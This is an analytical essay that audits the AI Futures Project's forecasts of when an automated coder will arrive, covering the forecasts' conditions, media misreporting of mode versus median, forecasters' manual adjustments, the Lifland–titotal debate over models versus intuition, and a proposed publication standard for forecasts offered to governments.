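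Until August 2026, the forecasters had not agreed on whether they were predicting what will happen or what would happen if nobody slowed progress down. Their supplementary material implied the first, but some of them explicitly assumed the second. They now forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This corrects a serious ambiguity, but it means that an official can't use the date directly as a prediction. If there is a 50 per cent chance of an automated coder by a certain date without a slowdown, and a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown that delays it past that date, the overall chance of an automated coder by then is 35 per cent.

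### What happened to the numbers

The fourth principle, "Mind the consequences", covers the effects of a number once people repeat it. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) describes how several newspapers misreported the December forecast. Some implied that the forecasters had been confident AI would reach a milestone in 2027. Some compared the old modal (single most likely) year with a date from the new model based on median inputs. Several also attributed the website's default date to Kokotajlo, although it came from Lifland's inputs.

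The mode and median of a single forecast can differ. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 25 per cent to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028, 12 per cent to 2029, and the rest to later years. The most likely year (the mode) is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50 per cent until 2029 (the median). A journalist who compares the first year with the second will report a two-year delay, even though the forecast hasn't changed.

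The project accepted some responsibility because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. It published a table of its forecasts and changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs. That prevents one misattribution, but readers could now make the opposite mistake and take Kokotajlo's date for the whole team's. Each prominent date should have a short label showing the forecaster, the statistic, the condition, and whether the date is the model's output or an adjusted forecast.

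### What the forecasters add by hand

The fifth principle, "mind the unknowns", is that modellers should admit what they don't know. The AI Futures Project does this better than most by publishing the model's results next to each forecaster's "all-things-considered" view and explaining the difference. In December, Lifland moved his median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. His adjusted 10th and 90th percentiles were mid-2027 and 2085.

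Brendan Halstead, who joined the published forecasts in August, thought the model too confident. He lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent, and by January 2035 from nearly 90 to 80 per cent. He also disclosed that nobody had updated the projections of computing power and labour since December, although he now expected more investment than he had then, so users can see that these inputs may be out of date.

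Other adjustments are harder to check. In December, Kokotajlo mentioned private information that pointed towards an earlier date. He may have had good reasons for keeping it private, but an auditor can't assess it. He could at least publish his forecast with and without it.

The record of past forecasts also has a small inconsistency. The December announcement put Lifland's adjusted median for an automated coder in mid-2032, but the April update listed the previous figure as early 2032. A correction made in between may explain the difference, but readers need a dated log to find out.

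The forecasters also compare AI 2027 with what has happened since its publication, which gives them the beginnings of a track record. In April, they used a figure of about 65 per cent for the pace of progress relative to the scenario. In August, they estimated 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. But between the two estimates they removed some old predictions and changed how they graded others, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up. They should calculate both figures by the same method.

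### Deciding with a flawed model

Someone could accept all these criticisms and still object that an audit is irrelevant, because people have to make decisions about AI whether or not a good model exists. Lifland makes this argument in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. His example is someone deciding whether to go to law school, which is expensive at first and pays off over a career. That person implicitly assumes that advanced AI is far away if they ignore it because it is speculative, or that it may be near if they avoid every costly commitment because the future is uncertain.

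Lifland lists five ways to make such a decision: use a quantitative model, adjust a model by intuition, make a numerical forecast by intuition alone, consider the timing without numbers, or not think about it. He prefers the first two for important decisions. He claims that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than the alternatives, but not that models of AI progress are accurate.

titotal, whose critique prompted the response, replied in advance to much of this. In physics, people generally want a model to have a strong theoretical basis or to have passed tests against data before they act on it, and titotal thought that the AI 2027 model had neither. They declined to offer a rival forecast because precise dates would only encourage overconfidence. Instead, they recommended plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" and warned against actions that would be disastrous if the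 forecast were wrong.

The forecasters agree with that recommendation but think it is too vague to follow without probabilities. If extreme uncertainty means that advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years, the chance that it arrives in the next ten is 1 per cent, and few people would change their plans. If it means giving some weight to what people at AI companies expect, the chance is much higher. So a robust plan still depends on a judgement about which dates are plausible.

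This is a good reply to anyone who wants to avoid numbers altogether, but it doesn't show that a flawed model improves on intuition. Lifland's record suggests that it may not. In mid-2024, his median for AI that matches top experts was 2035. Early versions of the timelines model helped move it to 2032 and then 2031. Corrections to that model helped move it back to 2033 in July 2025, and early results from the successor returned it to 2035 that November. The April update has since moved it earlier again, and nobody yet knows which date is closest. But for about a year, an unaudited model seems to have moved his median away from a date that his better model later supported.

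Some evidence also supports relying on intuition. Kokotajlo said he based *What 2026 Looks Like*, his well-regarded 2021 forecast, almost entirely on intuition. In 2025, Lifland instinctively set his forecast for a superhuman coder later than the model's output, and by December he thought the later date looked more accurate.

The best argument for explicit models is that other people can correct them. titotal could examine the forecasters' published code in a way that nobody can examine an intuition. But errors are only found if someone checks the model, so this is also an argument for audits.

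An audit can limit what people use a model for, rather than accept or reject the model outright. Despite its uncertainty, the AI Futures Model supports the claim that an automated coder could plausibly arrive within five years. A government could reasonably act on that claim by training more people to test AI systems, since those testers would be useful even if the automated coder didn't arrive until 2049. But Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 wouldn't justify closing the government's training courses for programmers, because if the automated coder came twenty years later, the country would have gone without new programmers for no reason.

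The same test works for Lifland's law student. Suppose she would regret enrolling only if the chance of advanced AI arriving before she graduates were above 40 per cent. If every plausible version of the model gives a figure between 5 and 30 per cent, she can enrol without knowing which is right. If some versions give 50 per cent, the model can't settle her decision, and she might look for a cheaper or shorter course. In both cases, she learns more from how the answer varies than from the median. So titotal's robust plans are compatible with the forecasters' numbers, provided the forecasters are honest about what could change them.

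### What a forecast for policymakers should publish

The list below is a new proposed publication standard, based on the seven rules, for AI forecasts offered to governments. Neither Saltelli and his colleagues nor the AI Futures Project has proposed such a standard.

1. **A simpler model alongside the main one (rule 1).** The forecasters should explain any large difference between the two results and list decisions that the forecast is not precise enough to support.
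2. **A table of assumptions (rule 2).** For each input, it should give the source, the date of the last update, and whether the value comes from measurement, a survey or judgement. It should include fixed values and the shapes of curves.
3. **Reasons for every range (rule 3).** Where private information has influenced the forecast, the forecasters should also publish a version without it.
4. **A record of criticism before release (rule 4).** Paid outside critics should have time to examine the model, and the forecasters should compare its results with past data and with a few values calculated by hand.
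5. **The equations, code and a dated log of changes (rule 5).** The equations and definitions should be in one place. The log should separate new data, corrected errors and changes of judgement, and give the effect of each on the date.
6. **The question and who chose it (rule 6).** The forecast should define the milestone, state any condition such as the absence of a slowdown, and report which questions officials and affected groups wanted answered.
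7. **A global sensitivity analysis of the published number (rule 7).** It should vary the inputs and the main structural assumptions together, rank them by their share of the variance, and show the interactions. If forecasters adjust the output by hand, they should publish both distributions.
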